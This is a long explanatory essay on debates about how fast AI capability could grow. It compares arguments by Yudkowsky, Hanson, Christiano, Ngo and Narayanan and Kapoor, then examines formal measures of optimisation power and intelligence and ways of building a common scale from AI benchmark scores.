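Chollet's point about culture is also weaker now, because language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. They therefore start with much of the external knowledge that he thought an isolated AI would lack, though it is still unclear how fast an AI could add to it. His claim about physics is more relevant to that question. If exponentially growing effort really brings only steady progress, reinvested intelligence would lead to what Yudkowsky called a fizzle. But physics has no agreed unit of progress, so Chollet's claim that progress has been steady is an impression, and an expert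 who ranked the discoveries differently could reach the opposite conclusion.

### What separated humans from chimpanzees

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Humans and chimpanzees diverged some six or seven million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky concludes that fairly small changes to a brain can have vast effects, including in areas where natural selection never tested it, such as rocket design.

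Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges a brain only if the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. In *New report*, a post announcing *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky also read the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that the benefit of each addition of brain tissue was rising, probably because the brain's wiring was improving. He warned against using brain size as a direct measure of intelligence.

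Yudkowsky's critics explain the gap mainly by culture. In a 2021 discussion with him, Ngo said that he had once found the comparison fairly convincing. After studying the details, Ngo came to think that the human breakthrough was partly due to a sharp cultural shift, which would not recur when people trained AIs. Hanson makes a similar claim in *The Age of Em*. He thinks that human brains at first allowed only faster innovation, and that sharing culture has a threshold beyond which a small difference in brains matters a great deal.

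A simple model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation invents ten new skills and passes on a fixed share of all the skills it has. If it passes on 90%, the total levels off at 100 skills, because the group then loses ten skills a generation and gains ten. If it passes on 99%, the total rises to 1,000. A slight improvement in teaching or copying therefore gives the group ten times as many skills, even though nobody has become more inventive.

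Christiano's explanation, in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), is that evolution had not selected chimpanzees strongly for skill in making technology, because it contributes little to finding the food, mates and allies they need to succeed. Some simple changes could therefore still make a large difference to that skill once evolution began to favour it. AI developers, by contrast, try from the start to make their systems useful and tend to take the easy gains as they appear. This is part of Christiano's broader argument that AI will improve continuously.

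The cultural explanation has some support from research on cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up until it exceeds what anyone could invent alone. Chimpanzees have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but researchers have found little sign that they improve these traditions from one generation to the next.

Dean, Kendal, Schapiro and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, compared groups of three- and four-year-old children with groups of chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. All the groups received a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before. Sliding a door gave the first reward, pressing a button gave a better one, and turning a dial gave the best. The children won stickers and the animals won food.

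The chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours per group, but only one of 33 reached the last stage and four more reached the second. None of the capuchins reached the last stage in 53 hours. The children had two and a half hours, yet in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the last stage. They showed one another what to do, copied each other's actions and gave stickers away, and those who received more of this help got further. The researchers saw no comparable teaching or sharing among the animals.

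So the children's success was closely tied to learning from one another. But the experiment can't separate the effects of culture from those of brains, because the children had already had several years of language and instruction, and a species needs a suitable brain to teach, imitate and talk. Yudkowsky can accept every result and still maintain that a change in brains made the difference. The growth of the human brain is equally ambiguous evidence, because a larger brain is more useful to an animal that has more to learn from others.

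For AI, it matters whether anything similar could happen again. Yudkowsky told Ngo that AIs would have advantages humans had lacked. People can't enlarge their brains or join them together, he said, but developers can run more and more of an AI, which he compared to "communication between humans, but squared". Ngo replied that it was then hard to improve a neural network's answers by giving it more computing power after training. Developers have since built models that reason at length before answering, and these do improve with more computing power, which supports Yudkowsky on this point.

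Yudkowsky also argued that complicated systems usually contain thresholds, and that people imagine AI progress as smooth only because they don't yet know its details. Ngo answered that humans would fill in whatever AIs couldn't do, which would make any threshold less abrupt. He suggested that early humans, who had no such help, would have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky said that something like this was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on the economy before it could bypass human workers. Ngo's argument depends on people remaining part of the process, so it weakens as AIs take over the remaining steps.

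### Experiments, data and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor shifted the focus of the argument from minds to institutions. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both greatly changed the world. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

People who argue that better reasoning need not bring rapid gains distinguish several stages that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers find better methods, companies turn these into products, people start to use the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines and retrained their workers.

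Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that the medical software company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms.

They were also unimpressed by figures for how many people use AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

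The need for experiments also limits how fast progress can be. A self-driving car company can't put a million untested cars on the road to collect data, so it has to expand gradually as the cars prove safe. Trials of new drugs on patients take years, however quickly someone thought of the drug. Much of what organisations know is not written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that most real tasks resemble chess, where machines far surpass people. They think chance and missing information limit what any mind can achieve in tasks such as predicting an election.

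The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, responded in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that AI was already spreading unusually fast because workers such as doctors could use a chatbot without waiting for their employers to adopt it. It also questioned whether the limits on how fast human researchers could make progress would apply to AIs that learned and worked much faster.

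Slow adoption matters little to an AI company that uses its own systems to do research. It can put a new model to work the day training finishes, without persuading hospitals to adopt it or redesigning factories. But it needs computing power to test its ideas, so experiments limit self-improvement more than adoption does. How much AI has actually sped up this research is an empirical question.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of strong AGI, their term for a very capable form of general AI. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. This narrowed their disagreement mainly to how soon anyone could build it.

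### Small effects and delayed effects

Better reasoning might achieve little even with unlimited laboratories, data and willing customers, or it might be able to achieve a lot but be held back until those inputs arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly make the second claim, since they expect AI to matter as much as electricity did. Their remarks about elections are closer to the first, because more equipment would not remove the element of chance. Hanson makes neither claim and objects only to the idea that one project would keep most of the gains.

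Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which people spend four thinking and six waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 6.4 weeks. Even an AI that thinks instantly needs six, so faster thinking alone can speed the project up by at most about 67%. But a better thinker might also choose better experiments. If the instant thinker needed only half as many, the project would take three weeks, making it more than three times as fast. An estimate that treats the number of experiments as fixed leaves out one of the main benefits of reasoning well.

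How much time an AI can save this way depends on the subject. In Go, experiments are quick and very easy to run, and better methods brought superhuman play within days. In medicine, patients have to take a drug for months before anyone knows whether it works. The Go result refutes a general claim that reasoning has no large effect, but it can't show how long the delay would be in medicine.

A few months of waiting for experiments would rule out the version of Yudkowsky's forecast measured in hours, but not the two-year version. A delay of several decades would rule out both.

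Slow early results would not show whether later progress would also be slow. If an AI's reasoning kept improving while people built the laboratories it needed, its discoveries would come slowly until the laboratories were ready, and might then come very quickly.

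## Formal definitions of optimisation power and where they fail

Yudkowsky's claim that one quantity describes evolution, people and machines depends on an exact measure of optimisation power, although the forecasts of sudden and gradual progress do not. He published a formula in 2008, which other researchers have since tried to repair or replace. These formulas can compare results within one task, once someone has described it in enough detail, but comparing different tasks requires further choices that the mathematics does not determine.

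### Yudkowsky's formula

If x is the outcome that actually happened, its optimisation power is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability under the baseline distribution. The logarithm turns each halving of the probability into one bit, and the minus sign makes the result positive.

Suppose a courier has 1,024 possible routes and, without planning, would be equally likely to take any of them. She takes the fourth best. Four routes are at least as good as hers, so the probability of doing at least this well without planning is 4/1,024, or 1/256, which corresponds to 8 bits of optimisation power. Now suppose that only 64 of those routes, including the best four, were plausible. The probability becomes 4/64, or 1/16, and her score falls to 4 bits, even though she drives the same route and arrives at the same time.

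*Measuring Optimization Power* allows simple counting when the outcomes are separate and finite. The score then depends on how finely someone divides them. If the courier can arrive early, on time or late, arriving on time puts her in the top two of three outcomes, which is worth 0.58 bits. Splitting "late" into 14 outcomes by length of delay puts the same arrival in the top two of 16, which is worth 3 bits.

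Measuring optimisation power with probabilities instead of counts of outcomes prevents the result from changing when one outcome is split into several, because their probabilities add up to the original. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and few real situations have a predefined list of outcomes to assign them to.

### What to leave out of the baseline

Yudkowsky illustrates predicting a mind with a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through unfamiliar streets. The visitor can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns. Because the visitor already believes that arrival is almost certain, a measure based on those beliefs would give the friend almost no bits of optimisation power. To get a useful score, the visitor has to imagine the friend turning at random at every junction while the streets, traffic and car stay as they are.

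Someone must already know which part of the world is the optimiser before calculating its optimisation power. This is easy for the driver of a car but much harder for natural selection, because no separate part of the living world does the selecting.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Oldenziel, 2023) reviewed several proposed measures, and its readers argued about the baseline. One pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A baseline can allow for this by making tacos less probable in the desert, but the reader thought that finding those probabilities was nearly the whole problem of working out how hard each task is. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky's score was always relative to an observer's beliefs, since it measures how surprised the observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimiser. On that reading,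 two observers who know different things can correctly give the same outcome different scores.

### Unknown preferences

The formula also needs the optimiser's preferences. If 30 coin flips give a jumbled sequence of heads and tails, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. With a fair coin as the baseline, the supposed mind would score 30 bits, the maximum possible.

Yudkowsky's solution was to count the bits needed to describe the preferences. Specifying one jumbled sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits, which cancels the 30 bits that the explanation saves. A preference for heads takes far fewer bits to describe, so it could be a good explanation of 30 heads in a row, but "this coin always lands heads" is even simpler. He thought that attributing preferences to a system was most useful when people could disturb it and still predict where it would end up,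 despite being unable to predict its next steps. A tiger fits this description because it follows prey that dodges, whereas an asteroid nudged off course does not correct its path.

A reader of the 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score. This method needs a penalty for complicated goals, because otherwise the goal of producing exactly what happened would always score highest.

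A fairly high score also doesn't always indicate an optimiser. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a case in which any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits would then be evidence that no optimiser was present, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 times. Whether a result is evidence of an optimiser depends on how probable it is with one as well as without one.

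### Effort and value

Bits measure how rare a result is, but rare results can be easy to produce. Yudkowsky defended his measure in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, an October 2008 reply to Hanson. A commenter on it compared two tasks. In the first, a program must print 10 million binary digits that are all the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the 10 million digits must form a music file that sounds pleasant. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet composing music is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can do.

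Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who guessed at random and was told only "right" or "wrong". People find it easy because they see the short program at once. His reply is consistent, but it means the score measures how hard a task is for a random guesser, who may find it hard for reasons that don't affect anyone else.

A commenter on the 2012 post gave a neater example. Finding the number that must be added to 17 to make 40 takes one subtraction. Finding which statements must be true for a complicated logical formula to hold may take an enormous search, and nobody knows a quick method that always works. If the two problems are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, both solutions are worth the same number of bits, although the second may take far more computation to find.

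The formula doesn't include time either, so a program that tries every possibility will eventually find the best one and get the highest score. One participant in the 2012 discussion answered that such a program would achieve nothing before a real deadline, so it would score close to zero. His opponent replied that the definition then had to include the deadline, since ten minutes and ten years of searching give different scores. They agreed in the end that a method can be scored only as part of a particular system with particular hardware.

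The 2012 post itself objected that bits don't measure how much better one result is than another. An AI's plan could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better, which would be no cause for alarm. Readers replied that the small gain would be due to the task, not the formula. Suppose plans have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit then gets a value of at least 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This reply answers the objection to the formula but weakens any forecast that uses it, because a large rise in bits may bring no noticeable rise in what an AI achieves.

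### Wealth, power and intelligence

Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also produce unlikely results. A president can get a bridge built by signing an order. The forum essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that such power comes mainly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate, and much less from clever scheming.

The baseline can separate a person's skill from their position only if it is chosen for that purpose. The president's bridge scores high against a baseline where the office is vacant, but against one where an ordinary politician holds the same office, it scores high only if the president used the office unusually well.

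Yudkowsky accepted that raw optimisation power includes resources. He wrote that when two equally intelligent minds compete, the wealthier one usually wins. He therefore defined intelligence more narrowly, as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, but if he had been free to use any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it. "Efficient" excludes evolution, because evolution tests designs by building them, and most of them fail.

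Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used. Hanson thought this made little sense, and Yudkowsky soon admitted that it was "handwaving". In Yudkowsky's own example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion calculations, but he suspected that the second was much better designed.

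Comparing the two minds with random guessing shows how misleading the ratio is. A guesser needs about 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion, tries to get a 40-bit result. If each try takes one calculation, the first mind does about as well as chance. For an 80-bit result, a guesser would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ tries, some 600 billion times as many calculations as the second mind used.

Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which gives the output on a task for each combination of inputs. He acknowledged that it would be hard to group different tasks and inputs together, and to decide which inputs count as intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that economists can add up different inputs because markets put prices on them, and that somebody has to judge what things are worth before there can be a price. Ideas are especially hard to add up, since a second copy of a file adds almost no value.

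He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs but not others. He was confident that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would design far better things than evolution has, so he could rank engineers higher. Deep Blue and a beaver have no such ranking, because each can do something the other can't.

### What happens when utilities enter the formula

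MacDermott and Oldenziel hoped to find a measure of optimisation as general as Claude Shannon's measure of information, which is expressed in bits and applies to messages on any subject. They wanted it to reflect how strongly outcomes are preferred as well as how they are ranked. For example, reaching the second-best of three outcomes seems a greater achievement if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

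Utilities are hard to use in a measure of optimisation power because their zero and unit are arbitrary, so adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 shouldn't affect the score. The first proposed solution was to measure each utility as a gain over the worst outcome, then calculate what share of the baseline's average gain came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

MacDermott and Oldenziel rejected this measure because adding a terrible outcome to the list changes the score, even if that outcome can't happen. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the middle one scores 0 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises its score to about 0.58 bits. MacDermott and Oldenziel wrote that such an addition could make the score arbitrarily low. Under their definition it actually returns the score to Yudkowsky's original one, though the measure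 is still unstable.

Later in 2023 they listed the properties they wanted. The score should:

- change smoothly when the probabilities or utilities change slightly;
- stay the same when someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive number;
- stay the same when someone adds a constant to all the utilities;
- be zero when an action leaves expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) at its baseline level;
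- be higher for an action that brings higher expected utility;
- average properly, so that tossing a coin between two actions earns the average of their scores.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird, meaning that it should reveal something expected utility does not. But they proved that a measure has all six listed properties only if it is expected utility with the zero moved to the baseline average and some choice of unit.

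The proof is short. If scores average properly, an action's score must be the average of separate scores for its possible outcomes. Those outcome scores must rank every gamble as expected utility does. By a standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike differ only in their zero and unit. The baseline requirement fixes the zero. The unit can still depend on the baseline and the preferences, so MacDermott and Oldenziel allowed that a clever choice of unit might produce something interesting.

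The theorem does not rule out Yudkowsky's measure, because the measure lacks some of the properties. With the same three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, an action that makes the middle outcome certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2, but it scores higher on average, at 0.79 bits, because it scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 bits the other half. Doing nothing averages 0.72 bits, which is also more than the certain middle outcome scores.

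Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that keeps the first five properties but gives up proper averaging. It defines an action's disturbance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the baseline probabilities p and the new probabilities q, which is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all outcomes. This disturbance doesn't depend on anyone's goals. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would raise expected utility at least as high as the action did, so any disturbance beyond that minimum adds nothing to the score. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to its baseline level.

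In the example, the smallest disturbance that gives an expected utility of 3 is 0.14 bits, which changes the probabilities from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The table compares the measures, using the difference between the worst and best outcomes as the unit for rescaled expected utility.

| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's score, in bits | Rescaled expected utility | Garrabrant's score, in bits |
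|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the middle outcome certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Gamble evenly on the worst and best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Make the best outcome certain | 4 | 1.58 | 0.42 | infinite |

Garrabrant's measure ranks the actions correctly, but it can score only an action's whole set of probabilities, not each outcome, because the score of a mixture isn't the average of its parts' scores. Tossing a coin to choose between the certain middle outcome and the gamble scores about 0.007 bits, although their scores average 0.06. The infinite score is a more serious problem for comparisons, because any action that makes the best outcome certain receives it, whether there were three possible outcomes or a million.

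One reader questioned the properties themselves, asking why getting a menial job should always score higher than a successful robbery that brings in less money, when the robbery may be harder to carry out. Anyone who wants to measure difficulty should drop the link with expected utility, but the link should stay in a measure of useful achievement, to which the theorem then applies.

### Successive acts

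MacDermott and Oldenziel left open how to add up several acts of optimisation. Bits of optimisation often don't add the way Shannon's information does for independent messages, where two messages of 3 bits each carry 6 bits together. Suppose two tasks each have four equally likely results, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and someone gets 2 points in each. Separately, each result is worth 1 bit, because half the possible results score at least 2. If only total points matter, 6 of the 16 possible pairs total at least 4, so the two results together are worth 1.42 bits instead of 2. How the bits combine matters for self-improvement, which is a long series of acts of optimisation.

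The 2024 post *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* raises a related difficulty about time. One gardener may have a superb garden in June that is full of weeds by September, while another keeps a fairly good one all summer. A preference ordering over the garden's state on a given day doesn't show who did better unless someone also chooses which day to judge or how to combine the days. Converting the ranking to bits lets us add up the days' scores, but the post points out that the task then becomes ordinary maximisation of a numerical reward.

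### Bits that depend on the unit of utility

The researcher John Wentworth found a different link between utility and bits. He assigned each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so better outcomes count as more probable. An efficient code based on these probabilities gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length.

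With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. The middle outcome takes 1.64 bits to describe, and an even gamble on the extremes takes 2.64 bits on average. The middle outcome is better by one bit, which equals the difference in expected utility. But doubling all the utilities makes the difference two bits without changing the preferences. Wentworth's result correctly translates utility into code length, but it can't show how much optimisation took place.

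*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats optimisation power as a parameter, k, rather than calculating it from results. At k = 0, the baseline distribution is unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability moves to the best outcomes. One example multiplies each baseline probability by e^(k × the outcome's value), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

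For outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, setting k to 1 gives the best outcome a probability of 72%. Halving the values and setting k to 2 gives the same result, so k depends on the scale used for the values. Within one problem, a higher k means a stronger optimiser, but a k of 2 in chess can't be compared with a k of 2 in medicine. Comparison within one problem is enough for Cross and colleagues, who only need to know what happens as power increases.

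### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) measures an agent's average performance over a vast range of environments, rather than how rare one result is. In each environment, the agent takes actions and receives observations and a numerical reward. Games, puzzles and jobs can all be described this way.

One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the player wins by guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that guess wins only 18% of rounds, while a player who notices the bias and switches to guessing two heads wins 81% from then on. A good general agent does well with either kind of coin.

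The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, which is 128 times the weight of one with a 10-bit program.

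This definition avoids several difficulties with Yudkowsky's. The environment sets the goal, so nobody has to infer the agent's preferences, and all rewards use the same range. But no program can compute K for every environment. A computer can only approach the true score gradually, so building a practical test is not straightforward (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

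The length of the shortest program, K, also depends on the programming language, or formally on the reference machine. This matters little for K alone, because switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible score for a given reference machine, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum under a different one. Any agent that a computer can run can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

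They invented an environment that rewards sticking to a routine, which can be any routine, however silly, such as always pressing the same button. An agent that follows the routine gets normal rewards, and one that ever departs from it gets nothing from then on. A reference machine can give such an environment nearly all the weight. An agent that always presses the button then does about as well as any agent could, and one that tries something else scores close to zero.

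Nobody would choose that reference machine in practice, and reasonable machines might still give similar scores. But the proof shows that we can't tell from the mathematics which machines are reasonable. Hutter, who invented the score with Legg, later called it "entirely subjective" in a paper with Leike.

Other researchers have suggested changes to the weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a way to choose them so that an agent acting at random always scores one half, which gives the scale a fixed point. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify giving simple environments more weight.

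A high average may also be of little use in the environment people live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would have to learn about roads from nothing, while Google's driving system starts out knowing a great deal about them. Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### No-free-lunch theorems

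The weights can't all be equal, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no method of predicting or searching beats another on average if every possible pattern is equally likely.

One way to predict a coin toss is to guess that it will match the last one, and another is to guess the opposite. Over all 1,024 possible series of ten tosses, both methods are right exactly half the time, and so is any cleverer method. Learning from earlier tosses doesn't help, because any sequence of them is followed by heads as often as by tails.

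Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that the real world is orderly, and the coin example shows how much this matters. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, predicting a match is right 82% of the time and predicting the opposite is right 18% of the time, so the theorem, though still true, doesn't apply to this coin.

The theorems allow one method to beat another in every environment that anyone will ever meet and lose only in chaotic ones, so they don't show that general intelligence is impossible, that every skill must come at the expense of another, or that AI must level off near human ability. Yudkowsky's claim that human intelligence is general is compatible with the theorems because he limited it to fairly simple, lawful environments. He also noted that if someone's preferences among the states of an orderly world followed no pattern, planning would be as useless to them as prediction is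 in a random world.

The theorems show that a scale that weights all environments equally would give every system the same score. A useful scale has to assume that some environments matter more than others, as Legg and Hutter did when they gave simpler ones more weight.

### Scoring by code length

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) proposes scoring a whole AI system, including its tools, by how many extra bits of information it needs to reproduce a target, such as the correct answer to a question. A system that already gives the answer a probability of 1/8 needs 3 more bits. Better systems need fewer, and a tool's value is the number of bits it saves.

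In one experiment, a language model had to answer questions that require looking up facts. It needed an average of 24.46 bits per answer without useful documents, 6.17 with relevant ones, and 21.52 with misleading ones. The reduction of 18.29 bits between the first two cases means that relevant documents made a typical correct answer about 320,000 times as probable.

This method can detect progress that success rates miss. If a system's chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, it still almost always fails, but its code length has fallen by 90 bits. Yudkowsky's formula measures how improbable a good result was without the optimiser, whereas code length measures how improbable it still is with the system. The reduction in code length is closer to a measure of what the system or tool has contributed.

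These reductions can be hard to interpret, though. Qin and Zhang tested a model on 6,005 chess moves, and a tool that told it which moves were legal reduced the bits needed per move from 9.83 to 6.55. But a chess position usually has 30 to 40 legal moves, so the model with the tool still predicted moves worse than random choice among the legal ones, which would need only about 5 bits.

In another test, systems had to produce proteins that a checking program would accept as members of a given family. Letting a system see why its attempts had failed raised its success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average bit count from 403 to 28. Most of that reduction came from how Qin and Zhang scored failures. For each failure, they counted the bits needed to spell out the original protein exactly, which must have been roughly 1,200. A different penalty would have given a different reduction for the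 same improvement in success rate.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a system uses and how strict the judge is. When a system compressed short stories and later rebuilt their meaning, letting it try 64 summaries instead of one reduced the bits needed per story from 292 to 128. Requiring it to preserve more of the plot increased the number of bits. Qin and Zhang therefore describe ability as a curve that changes with computing power, and say comparisons across tasks must report the data, the judge's standard, the computing power used and the unit. Their experiments were small, and they warn against applying the figures to AI systems in everyday use.

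### Choices behind a number for several domains

Suppose a chess program achieves 40 bits in chess and 2 bits in route planning, while a general assistant achieves 10 bits in each. If both tasks count equally, the chess program averages 21 bits and the assistant 10. If route planning counts nine times as much as chess, the chess program averages 5.8 bits and the assistant still averages 10, so which system ranks higher depends on how the tasks are weighted.

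The ranking is safe from such reversals only when one system does at least as well as the other on every task with the same resources. That gives the partial ordering Yudkowsky fell back on. Anyone who wants a single number for systems with different strengths has to specify:

- which tasks count, and how much weight each has;
- which outcomes count as different, and how to rank them or how much each is worth;
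- what would have happened without the system;
- how much time, computing power, data and outside help the system may use;
- whether the score describes one result or an average over many attempts, and when to judge it.

Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. The figure depends on which goods they include and how much weight they give each one, but it is still useful because they publish the list and apply it consistently. Indices fitted to AI test scores are similar, since their designers make many of these choices when they select the tests.

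## Common scales built from AI test results

AI researchers mostly compare systems by giving many of them the same tests and looking for patterns in the scores, rather than by using a formula for optimisation power. If systems that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, a single number can summarise most of the results.

### How much one factor explains

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single ability lies behind people's results on different mental tests, the idea Hanson disputed. Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce the correlations between test scores. In the simplest case, a test's "loading" is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains. If the loading is 0.8, the factor explains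 64% of the variation, and specific skills and chance account for the rest.

In people, one factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation across a set of mental tests. Among language models, the share is often higher. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports 65.6% across 12 tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across ten tests and 156 models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models ranked on 17 tests and found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests. Correlations were almost as high between tests of different kinds (0.68) as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

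However, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors fitted the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one. The paper named them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three abilities still tended to rise together. A factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests cover, and according to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicting results suggest that AI tests don't yet cover enough.

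The choice of models also affects how strongly test results correlate. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed correlate because all three increase with age. A factor analysis would find one strong factor, but teaching a child more words would not make her run faster. Language models have likewise become larger and better trained every year, so almost any two skills will correlate across models released over several years. In Hanson's example, overlapping modules produced correlations without any general ability.

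In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham described two possible explanations for why AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

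Burnham found what he considered weak evidence for the contingent world in the variation that the largest component of the scores left unexplained. That component accounted for about half the variation. The next was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that scored highly on it tended to be good at long computer tasks and poor at vision and advanced maths. The top five were Claude Opus 4 and four versions of Claude Sonnet, all made by Anthropic, so he called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming, but this had not made its models exceptional at maths.

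The distinction matters for Yudkowsky's forecast. In a deep world, an AI that made itself better at AI research would also get better at chemistry and strategy, whereas in a contingent world it might become an excellent AI researcher and still need separate training for everything else. The contingent world is closer to Hanson's view of ability as a collection of parts. We can't tell which world we live in from a high percentage in a factor analysis.

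### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis needs the same models to be run on most of the same tests. But developers stop using a test once their models get nearly everything right, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solved this by linking tests through models that were run on more than one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method, which Google DeepMind funded.

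They assume that the score of model m on test b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On a test with a steep slope, a slightly better model scores much higher.

A small example shows how the linking works. Suppose that model C never took the easy test.

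| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| B | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| C | not taken | 88% | 2 |

Setting the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. Model A scores 50% on this test, so A's ability is 0. Model B scores 73%, which is σ(1), so B's ability is 1. B also scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1. A's ability is one unit below that difficulty, and A scores 12% on the hard test, which is about σ(−2), so the test's slope is 2. C scores 88% on the hard test, which is σ(2), so C's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 2. The formula predicts that C would also score 88% on the easy test.

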